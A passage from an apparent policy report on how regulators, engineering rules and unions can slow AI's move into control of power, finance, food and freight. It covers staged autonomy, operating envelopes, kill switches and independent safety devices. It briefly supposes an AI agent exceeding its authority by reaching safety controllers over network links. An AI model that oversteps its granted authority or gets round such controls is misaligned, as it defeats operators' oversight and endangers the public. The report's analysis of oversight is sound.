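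The owner must also write down why a change didn't need approval. It sends the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months and keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. The NRC thus learns about changes it didn't have to approve, while most financial authorities don't collect data on AI adoption. Like a vendor under the AI Act, the owner makes the first judgement itself, but NRC inspectors check samples of the written evaluations.

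Approval can take years. In January 2008 Duke Energy asked to replace the analogue protection system at its Oconee plant in South Carolina with a digital one, and the NRC agreed two years later. A system that learns from data would be harder to assess than Duke's, which followed fixed rules that engineers could test exhaustively.

So far the NRC has seen little need for separate AI rules. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, as saying that a review found the existing regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt". The agency's guidance does have gaps. For example, according to Nuclear Engineering International, advice on keeping control rooms fit for people to work in might need to focus on protecting the equipment instead if AI ran a plant by itself. Fierce Network's opinion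 article *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* criticizes the United States for still having no nuclear rules written for AI. The NRC described its approach as "evolving" on a web page it updated in November 2026.

Section 50.59 applies to software of every kind, so the lack of an AI rule matters less than the complaint suggests. How strict the change controls remain matters more. According to MeriTalk, the American regulators, in a report with their British and Canadian counterparts, called the pace of AI "somewhat antithetical" to the industry's slow and methodical way of making changes. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a large revision of its rules that, according to Power Magazine, would update the controls on changes to a plant's licensing basis. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". If the revision raised the thresholds in section 50.59, owners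 could install more AI without the NRC's prior approval.

The nuclear rule is a good example of pacing, because an AI system faces more scrutiny the more it could affect safety. But the rule depends on the safety analysis report, in which the owner describes how the plant is supposed to stay safe. Without that description, a regulator couldn't judge whether a change makes the plant more dangerous. Food distributors have no such document, and writing one for every company would take years.

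### Power grids

The rest of the American power system has no comparable approval rule. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and federal regulators make them mandatory. Companies that break them can face fines of more than $1 million a day. The standards apply in the same way whether or not software uses AI, and they don't limit how much of the grid AI may control.

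Some rules affect what a grid company can do with an AI dispatcher. The people in its control room must hold a NERC certificate, and the company must keep its part of the grid reliable whatever software it uses. Cybersecurity standards require it to authorise and document changes to the software on important control systems. For the most critical systems, it must normally test a change before installing it.

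In all these cases the company approves its own deployment. Auditors visit the main grid operators about once every three years to check whether they have followed the standards. A company that lets its dispatcher start acting without approval shortly after an audit might not be audited again for almost three years.

NERC also requires grid operators to plan for losing their main control centre and to test the plan every year. This form of manual fallback protects against the loss of a building, but not against a fault in an AI model if the backup centre runs the same model. A standard requiring a yearly exercise without the model would fit easily alongside the existing one, though new standards usually take years to write and approve.

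State utility commissions, which set the prices that many electricity companies may charge, can also discourage a deployment by refusing to let a company recover the cost of an investment they consider unwise. A price review often takes most of a year, and the commission can ask for evidence that a new system works. This power is most effective for expensive projects and has little effect on an AI model that costs a few thousand dollars a month.

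### Banks and their supervisors

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly published the main American guidance on models in banks. It advises banks to test a model before relying on it, have it challenged by experts who did not build it, and monitor it afterwards. In a well-run bank, these experts can refuse a model or restrict its use. Their review may take days for a simple model and months for a complicated one.

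The agencies revised the guidance in 2026, but it doesn't have the force of law. It also doesn't fit AI agents well. The 2011 text defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default, but an agent can also read an email, open an account and move money. A bank could validate the language model inside the agent and still know little about what the agent will do with its permissions.

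Supervisors began to ask banks directly about their AI agents in the autumn of 2026. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have questioned banks of all sizes. The agencies ask what limits banks place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether they can trace an agent's decisions. They also ask what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people still take part in key decisions, and how the bank would shut down an autonomous system.

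These are the right questions for pacing because they concern authority as well as whether a bank uses AI. But according to the sources, regulators were still collecting information and not yet telling banks what to do. A bank that answers poorly faces no automatic delay.

Under American law, a supervisor that finds a serious problem can order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound" practice, usually after a hearing held 30 to 60 days after formal notice. If the practice threatens the bank with insolvency or heavy losses, the supervisor can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately. Banks often change the practice earlier to avoid a formal order, so supervisors have more influence than their formal powers suggest, and that influence is hard to measure from outside.

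European supervisors rely on similar pressure. According to the Khaleej Times, they are asking euro-area banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some firms still had significant gaps. British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to look at recovery systems fully independent of their main technology. They intend to work with the industry and don't plan new requirements.

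### Suppliers that many banks share

A bank supervisor can question every bank and still miss a fault in a supplier they all use. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, therefore lets European authorities designate technology suppliers as critical to finance, inspect them and recommend changes. Banks must also tell their supervisor about planned contracts for technology that supports critical functions, and must have a way to leave those contracts.

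The supervisor doesn't have to approve the contract before it starts. If a critical supplier fails to deal with serious risks, national supervisors can, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or stop using its service. If hundreds of banks depend on that supplier, a suspension could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. The power is more credible if the banks have tested their exit plans.

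The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It had no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI, which most firms in the Cambridge survey relied on. Many banks use AI models through one of the listed cloud companies, so the authorities have some indirect view of those models, but they have less influence over the developers that train and update them.

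Britain has had a similar system since January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, and the financial regulators can investigate those suppliers and give them instructions. If a supplier breaks the rules, the regulators can restrict or forbid the services it provides to financial firms. These powers don't apply until the Treasury designates a supplier, even if banks already depend on it heavily.

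International bodies can't refuse a deployment. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, issued warnings and recommended practices on AI in 2026. Noelle Murata, an engineer at Xcape, told Global Security Mag that such documents were not binding but that supervisors would use them as the template for judging institutions. Xcape sells security services, but her prediction is plausible because national supervisors often turn the board's recommendations into their own expectations. Until they do, a bank can ignore the recommended practices without breaking any law.

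### Food and freight

The AI Act's list of high-risk infrastructure leaves out food, so a supermarket chain could let AI decide all its orders without any of the duties that apply to AI that controls traffic lights. Food authorities have strong powers, but they use them to keep food safe to eat. In the United States, a food factory must identify hazards such as bacteria and show that its controls work, in some cases within 90 days after production begins. The Food and Drug Administration can stop a factory's sales by suspending its registration if its products could seriously harm people. None of these rules requires anyone to check whether an AI ordering system could cause food shortages.

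In logistics, authorities regulate vehicles much more closely than the software that plans their journeys. An aircraft maker needs approval for its flight-control software, and California can suspend a driverless taxi company's permit. A port operator needs no similar permission to schedule its cranes with AI. The AI Act covers road traffic management, but not ports, warehouses or rail freight planning.

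Machines are a partial exception, because from January 2027 the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an outside assessor to examine safety components that use machine learning and can change their behaviour over time. This could include a port crane that learns to avoid collisions, or a guard system on a food-processing line. The EU's 2026 amendments exempted machinery from the AI Act's main requirements, and the Commission must add equivalent protections to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

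As a result, an assessor may be able to refuse an AI safety device on a single crane, while the vendor of an AI system that protects a national power grid can assess it without outside review. The machinery rule covers the safety of people near the crane, but not the effect on a country's food imports if the scheduling software stops every crane in the port.

| Part of the service | AI Act's high-risk duties | Other checks |
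|---|---|---|
| Food ordering and distribution | None | Food safety rules, which cover contamination but not shortages |
| Freight scheduling, ports and warehouses | None | Machinery rules for cranes and similar equipment |
| Road traffic management | Yes, for safety components | Road safety law |
| Bank lending to individuals | Yes, for credit scoring | Financial supervision |
| Trading, payments and fraud detection | None | Financial supervision |

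The last two rows differ because the AI Act's finance rules protect individuals from unfair decisions. They cover credit scores and the pricing of life and health insurance. An AI agent that makes payments for a large bank could do far more damage to the economy than a faulty credit score, but the act leaves its control to financial supervisors. Even for credit scoring, the act treats a bank's duty to monitor the system as fulfilled if the bank follows the governance rules in financial law.

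### Which American measures bind?

The United States has no general law that requires approval for AI in infrastructure. In August 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI. *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) discusses how the order could reshape cybersecurity, funding and security standards for vulnerable essential services. An executive order binds federal agencies, but it can change what a private utility must do only if Congress has already given an agency power over that utility.

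NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance on how organisations can identify, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems. NIST adapts the framework to particular fields, including critical infrastructure, through "profiles". An operator can adopt the critical infrastructure profile, use parts of it or ignore it, but the profile could become important if a regulator, an insurer or a state law referred to it.

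Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 applies when AI controls a critical infrastructure facility, in whole or in part. The company that deploys the system must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or a similar standard. This requirement is binding, but the policy is due after deployment and does not need an official's approval. The act also limits the state's power to restrict the private use of computers, which may make a stricter rule harder to pass.

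Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not cancel any state law, because only Congress or a court can do that, but a state considering an approval rule for AI in infrastructure now has reason to expect a lawsuit.

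A broad federal ban on state AI regulation could have unexpected effects, depending on its wording. States regulate electricity prices, insurance and road use under laws much older than AI. If Congress overrode only laws written specifically for AI, a utility commission could still refuse to approve spending on an AI dispatcher because it was unreliable. If the ban covered any state decision that restricts AI, it might remove one of the few existing checks on how utilities use it.

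### Are sector rules enough?

Some critics think a general law on AI in critical infrastructure would do more harm than good. *Critical Risks*, an early 2024 essay from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argues that the American definition of critical infrastructure is far too broad to base regulation on. The sixteen sectors it covers include casinos, perfume makers and ride-sharing services. By the government's figures, which probably count some activity twice, the chemical, commercial facilities and healthcare sectors alone make up more than half of the economy.

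The essay explains that officials designed the sectors after 2001 for sharing information about threats, where including too many companies does little harm. The same list of sectors would work badly for a law that imposes real costs. Regulators wouldn't know which companies to deal with first, and many companies might postpone harmless projects while they waited to find out whether the law applied to them. The essay finds that a 2023 Senate bill, which its sponsors considered narrow, could have covered driverless taxis and the cooling systems of data centres.

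This is a good argument against applying an approval rule to all sixteen sectors, but a weaker one for relying on the existing sector regulators. The Mercatus Center doesn't claim that those regulators are enough. It accepts that the risks may justify regulation and proposes that Congress first draw up a much shorter list of systems the country can't do without.

The nuclear rule is the best evidence that sector rules can be enough. It can stop an AI system from taking over a reactor's cooling pumps, even though nobody wrote it with AI in mind. But few other sectors have a licence, a written safety case and a regulator that reviews changes. Telling food distributors to follow their sector's rules when they deploy AI would have almost no effect, because those rules don't cover interruptions to supply.

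Sector regulators may also miss a dependence that several sectors share. If a power company, a bank and a port all rent the same model, each regulator may conclude that its own company has a reasonable supplier. Someone would have to combine information from all three regulators to notice the shared dependence. A cross-sector law could be limited to making operators of the most important services report which models they rely on, without regulating every business in sixteen sectors.

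The AI Act's short list spares most companies unnecessary work, but its three conditions also leave out small operators that share a model, and any designated company whose vendor can plausibly call a system an optimiser. A rule based on what the software can do would avoid some of these gaps. For example, it could apply to any system that can cut off an essential service to many people without a person's approval, whatever the sector or the vendor's stated purpose.

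Most existing rules also don't require a decision when an AI system is given more authority. A company can turn off the approval step in its AI dispatcher by changing a setting. At a nuclear plant, that change would require a written evaluation and probably the NRC's consent. In the other services, whether anyone outside the company hears about it depends largely on when an audit takes place or what a supervisor happens to ask.

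| Sector | Who can say no | When | On what evidence | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy: US nuclear plants | The NRC | Before a change that meets any of the eight criteria | A written safety evaluation | Often months, and two years at Oconee |
| Energy: power grids | The company itself; in the EU also the vendor, then national authorities | Before use for the company and vendor, afterwards for authorities | Change records in the US; the vendor's own assessment in the EU from December 2027 | US audits about every three years; EU orders normally take effect within 15 working days |
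| Food | Food authorities, for contamination only | Mostly after production starts | Hazard plans and inspections | Nobody reviews ordering software |
| Finance | The bank's own experts, then supervisors | Before use inside the bank; at any time for supervisors | Model tests, records and answers to questions | Days to months inside the bank; a US order usually needs a hearing 30 to 60 days after notice |
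| Logistics | Vehicle and aviation authorities, and assessors of some machines | Before the vehicle or machine enters service | Technical tests and safety documents | Months or years for an aircraft; nobody reviews scheduling software |

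## How can engineering rules limit what AI may do?

An operator can give an AI system authority in steps, ask for test results before each step, and limit the system with simpler devices that it cannot override. These rules can apply when a company lets a system it already owns do more, which most laws do not cover. Experience in stock markets and control rooms suggests that automatic limits are more dependable than a person watching a screen, although badly designed limits have made some emergencies worse.

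### From shadow running to control

If a grid company buys an AI dispatcher, engineers start by testing it away from the live grid. CISA recommends beginning with quick, rough tests, then running more realistic ones that include real control hardware, and only then holding live trials.

The AI dispatcher then runs in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and writes a plan every five minutes, but nobody uses the plans. Engineers later compare them with what the human dispatchers did. This exposes mistakes, such as a plan that relies on a power station under repair, without putting customers at risk. But the grid was run on the human plans, so engineers can only estimate in a simulator how it would have responded to the AI's.

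Next, the dispatchers see the AI's plans and decide whether to follow them. A high acceptance rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because dispatchers may simply agree with a recommendation they have just read. One day a week, the company could ask them to write their own plans before they see the AI's.

CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant. If the company uses a one-way link while the AI runs in shadow mode or gives advice, an engineer has to install a new connection before the AI can act with approval, and no one can bypass that step by changing a setting.

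Once the system acts alone, an operating envelope limits its commands. It might be allowed to raise or lower any power station's output by up to 20 megawatts in five minutes, but not to start or stop a station, or to use the reserve that covers the loss of the largest one. A separate program that the AI cannot edit rejects any command outside these limits and alerts a dispatcher.

The company might set conditions like these:

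| Stage | Evidence needed to move up | Event that moves the system back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | A year of safe plans, including the winter peak | A major change to the model or the grid restarts the comparison |
| Advice | Plans at least as good as those dispatchers write independently | Dispatchers reject more than an agreed share of plans |
| Action with approval | Enough failure-free hours, and a successful drill without the AI | Dispatchers approve a faulty plan that engineers planted as a test |
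| Closed-loop control inside the envelope | The same evidence again for any wider envelope | A breached safety threshold, a failed drill, or weather beyond the tested range |

Expanding what an AI system may do should require a decision, but the restrictions should return automatically when something goes wrong. CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to its non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls too low. This protects customers only if those systems still work and the staff can still run them.

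### What the allied guidance recommends

CISA and its partner agencies based their December 2025 guidance on four principles: operators should understand AI and its risks, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

Part of considering the task is asking whether an established technology would be good enough. In a fictional example, an operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires false alarms to be rare. The operator can later use these targets to judge whether the system is worth keeping.

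The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to create points where a person steps in. Operators should also log the AI's actions under its own identity, so investigators can tell them apart from those of people and other machines.

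In the section on fail-safes, the agencies ask operators to make sure that every process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that emergency plans explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. An agent built on a language model could still affect safety while doing another job, such as saving fuel, so operators should apply this advice to everything the agent can change.

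All of this is voluntary, and the guidance leaves operators to decide how long a test should last and where to set the thresholds.

Sharma and Pursiainen match their four oversight modes to sectors, mainly for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. In transport and food, a person would supervise routine operation and could interrupt it. Where a failure could cause serious harm, including interruptions to the food supply, a person would have to approve actions in advance. A system may need to switch modes as conditions change, for example when a routine fault on a power grid grows into a large outage.

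Engineering rules that draw on recent technical documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC allow more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take over in time. Taking over in time is probably the hardest condition to meet, since a supervisor may have had nothing to do for months before the emergency.

### How long must a test run?

The rarer a failure has to be, the longer it takes to show that it is rare. Suppose an AI dispatcher fails on average once in *n* hours. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without a failure is:

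(1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

The company wants to be 95% confident that failures are rarer than one in *n* hours. It therefore needs a test that a system failing exactly that often would have only a 5% chance of passing:

*t* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/*n*) ≈ 3*n*

To show that it fails less than once per 10,000 hours, the dispatcher must run for about 30,000 hours without a failure, which takes 3.4 years at one site. If it fails once during the test, the total rises to about 47,000 hours, or 5.4 years.

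A supplier could offer to run the test at 100 sites at once and finish in 12.5 days, but this would be equivalent to 3.4 years at one site only if the sites failed independently. They all use the same model, so a fault that appears only in severe frost would be present at every site and go undetected at all of them during 12.5 days in June. An event that happens once a year on average has about a 3% chance of occurring in any 12.5-day period, compared with 97% in 3.4 years. Using more sites does help find faults that depend on local equipment, such as an unusual type of generator.

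*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars did cause deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone before they sell the cars.

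The formula also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same during the test. Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher in software reliability, makes this point in a mailing-list message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). An AI supplier may update its model every month. In that time, one site gains about 730 hours of experience, which is only enough to show that failures happen less than once in about 240 hours, or ten days. If an update could change how the model behaves, the hours from the old version no longer count in full.

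A company can shorten testing by limiting the harm that a failure can do. If the envelope is so narrow that the worst mistake wastes some fuel, the company might accept one failure in 1,000 hours, a rate that takes only about four months to test. It can then widen the envelope as failure-free hours add up.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Financial markets have more experience than most infrastructure with software that acts faster than people can check it. On 6 May 2010, an American fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, puts the sale at $4.1 billion and notes that a sale of this size would usually take five hours.

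According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund manager's algorithm placed sell orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This works if high volume means that many people want to buy. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing many of the same contracts back and forth. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

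FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below its opening level. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51 as the price rose. Many individual shares continued to fall after the pause, and a few briefly traded for a cent.

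The fault at the broker Knight Capital was inside one company. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a Knight program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never checked whether Power Peg still worked.

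In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. Knight installed it in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the switch turned on the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders for purchases and sales that it had already completed. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

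Knight had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Senior staff could see the position growing on a screen that did not show the limit. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

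### Do market brakes work?

Exchanges and brokers use several automatic controls to limit trading. A price band blocks trades too far from the recent price. A trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops trading in one share or the whole market for a set time. A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones.

The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence that a short halt can help. Slides from the SEC (2010) show that the rebound began with the pause. Since the large seller was still active afterwards, the pause probably worked by giving buyers time to return. But an advisory committee warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

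Benzinga's *SEC Report* quotes the regulators' finding that the crash triggered none of the market-wide circuit breakers. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall, and after 2:30 p.m. even that would not normally have stopped trading. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share covered by the rule that moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010). A single mistaken trade could trigger this halt, so exchanges began replacing it with price bands in 2013. For most large companies' shares, the band is normally 5% above or below the average price over the previous five minutes. Trading in a share halts only if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

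On 24 August 2015, the bands caused nearly 1,300 trading halts, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Each halt followed its rule, but together they made prices harder to work out. Traders couldn't tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held weren't trading, and some funds fell much further than their holdings.

The market-wide circuit breaker now stops US stock trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%. It did so on four days in March 2020, and a working group of exchanges and financial firms later concluded that it had worked as intended. That is encouraging, though nobody knows how prices would have moved without it.

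China's stock market circuit breaker failed within a week of taking effect in January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the year's first trading day, the index hit the 7% limit within minutes of reopening after the first halt. On 7 January the whole session lasted less than half an hour, including the halt, and regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

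The thresholds were so close together that investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen and colleagues use a theoretical model to show how a breaker can increase volatility and draw prices towards its threshold. The breaker was probably not the only cause of the selling in China. Investors there were also worried about the currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

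Limits on a single firm avoid this problem, because they don't trap anyone else. An SEC rule already required Knight to block orders that would exceed its capital limits before they reached the market, but Knight's main monitoring tool tracked only completed trades. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a selling algorithm because the trader had dismissed a pop-up with hundreds of warnings, most out of sight unless he scrolled down. He cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion. The hard limits blocked more of the order than the warnings did, but Citigroup had set them too high.

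A market can close for 15 minutes with little direct harm, but a power grid can't. A kill switch for an AI dispatcher therefore has to transfer control to another system, such as fixed-rule automation. China's mistake with trading halts could also recur on a grid. If thousands of home batteries run on software that accounts for a rule stopping charging at a certain level of demand, they may all start charging early, before demand reaches that level.

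### Safety devices the AI can't override

Chemical plants and power stations commonly have safety systems separate from the ones that run them. If the pressure in a tank rises too far, a simple controller with its own sensor opens a relief valve, whatever the main control system is doing. Sharma and Pursiainen note that a 2024 ISO and IEC report on AI in safety functions includes this approach of putting non-AI protection around AI-controlled equipment.

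A separate safety device can reduce risk to a level that testing the AI alone could not demonstrate. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and the device fails to respond once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, they coincide about once in 10 million hours, or 1,140 years. The device is also much quicker to test. About 3,000 trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, and at one trial a minute they would take 50 hours.

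Sharing a component can undo most of this benefit. If one in 50 of the AI's dangerous mistakes comes from a faulty sensor that the safety device also uses, both fail together about once in 54 years. The device therefore needs its own sensor, power supply and software, and the AI should not have access to any account that can change the device's settings.

In 2017, attackers used a network connection from a Saudi petrochemical plant's other systems to install malicious software on its safety controllers. The controllers had a physical key that could have prevented changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them. The attackers apparently made a mistake, and the plant shut down safely. An AI agent that exceeded its authority could use the same kind of connection.

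Updates need similar protection. CrowdStrike responded to its outage by releasing them in stages, but Knight's failure shows that each stage must also be followed by a check. A grid company could install a new model at one control centre, confirm which version every machine is running, and wait through a period of high demand before installing it elsewhere. It should also rehearse going back to the old version, since Knight's attempt to do so multiplied the damage.

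### Drills without the AI

Operators can test whether they could manage without an AI system by switching it off. In a drill, the grid company might disconnect the AI dispatcher for an eight-hour shift while a team watches, ready to reconnect it. It would record how long people take to produce a plan, how many mistakes they make and how much extra fuel the plan uses. The company should include staff hired after it began using the AI, and hold some drills without warning and on difficult days. A simulator can add storms and breakdowns that would be too dangerous to test on customers.

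Airlines have long faced the same problem with autopilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a drill should test planning and diagnosis as well as memory of which buttons to press.

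Manual fallback has worked in a real emergency. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies by taking over their control systems. Staff restored power within hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. They could do this because the substations still had manual switches and enough people knew how to use them. A utility that saves money by removing the switches or cutting the staff who can operate them loses this option.

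### When people can't check in time

Human approval works best when a person has enough time, independent information and few decisions to make. In an emergency, all three conditions tend to be missing. Two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. An AI system that asked for approval at such a moment would add to the operators' workload.

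Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recreated this kind of overload with a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 participants were mostly young engineers from master's courses. In the hardest scenario, the cooling failed and alarms flooded the screen. For 18 minutes, the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down, until a colleague outside could repair the fault. One group had no special help. The others had filtered alarms, filtered alarms with on-screen procedures, or both plus an AI adviser. Some measures from the plant's ordinary logs, which include reaction times, helped to predict whether an operator would respond correctly. A company could use such logs to notice when an operator is too overloaded to approve anything.

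An AI adviser can save time in such a crisis. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes one, built for a formaldehyde plant simulator, that shows the probable cause of a failure and a short procedure before the alarm sounds. But the operator may then start from the AI's diagnosis even when it is wrong.

Linda Skitka and colleagues measured this danger in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, and some of them also had a computer that pointed out problems. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. When the computer failed to mention a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

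Professionals might do better than the students, who had little training and nothing at stake. But if approvers in a control room performed as the students did, they would stop only about a third of the AI's bad recommendations. The EU's AI Act will require competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but being competent doesn't give them more time to review each recommendation.

An operator can work within these limits by requiring approval less often. A dispatcher who needs four minutes to check a plan properly can check 15 an hour, so if the AI sends 60, at least three quarters go through without a proper check. The operator could let the AI make small changes inside the envelope and require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as disconnecting a town. It could also show the approver readings from a sensor the AI doesn't use.

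Engineers can measure whether approvers are paying attention by planting faulty plans among the real ones. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The envelope would have to block any planted plan that a dispatcher approved by mistake.

Human approval is too slow for the fastest events. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car, even when nothing was urgent. A short circuit can damage a grid in a fraction of a second, so fixed-rule devices have to disconnect the faulty line without waiting for approval. For slower events, operators have to decide in advance what happens if an AI system's request for approval goes unanswered. In many cases the safest default is to leave the equipment as it is. If demand is changing too fast for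 that, fixed-rule automation can take over until a dispatcher responds.

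## What can unions, insurers, courts and buyers do?

Groups other than regulators can also hold up an AI deployment. Under the dockworkers' contract at container ports on the US East and Gulf Coasts, a terminal operator can't buy new technology that affects dock work until the union has agreed to the terms or an arbitrator has set them. Insurers can charge more for AI or refuse to cover it, courts can make companies pay for harm, and buyers can put conditions in their contracts. The dockworkers' contract controls AI more directly than these other measures do, but it covers only unionised terminals and is meant to protect jobs.

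### The port contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, 45,000 of whom went on strike when its contract expired at the end of September 2024. According to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025), they returned to work after three days with a promised pay rise of 62% over six years, on condition that the two sides also agreed on automation by 15 January.

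The talks stalled in November. The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), complained that the union wanted to restrict technology that some ports had used for nearly two decades (USMX (2024)). The two sides reached a deal in January 2025, and Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025) reports that nearly 99% of the union's voters approved it in February. The contract runs until 30 September 2030.

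USMX's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". The previous contract had a similar ban, according to IHS Markit. The new one also forbids remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships, and the use of AI for clerical work, including recording containers at the gate, tracking them in the yard and planning how to load a ship. An employer that used AI to draw up loading plans would probably break the contract even if a clerk approved each plan.

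Employers can introduce technology that the contract doesn't ban if they follow a procedure. Before buying it, they must notify the union and explain how it will affect safety, productivity and jobs. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle it, and an unresolved dispute goes to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator's decision is binding, so the union can't veto the technology, but it can delay deployment by about six months plus the time arbitration takes. A minor change that affects no jobs can skip the procedure if both sides agree.

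Unlike most laws, the contract also covers changes to software that is already in use. If a change to a terminal's operating software would alter anyone's job, the employer must refer it to the committee. Selected clerks can see who has changed information in the system, but they can't change it themselves. Cybersecurity updates are exempt, so the rule doesn't delay urgent patches.

The union can demand an audit of any technology that has been through the procedure. An operator that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a large terminal might accept as a cost of doing business. But if the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour, which is a much bigger threat.

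The ban on AI lasts only as long as the union wants it and can enforce it. West Coast dockworkers have a different union, and their contract allows "no interference by the Union" with employers' right to use labour-saving devices, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025). Most essential services have no comparable agreement. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and very few farms have one.

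A union also has little reason to object to a danger that doesn't threaten jobs, such as every port depending on the same supplier.

### Do automated ports work faster?

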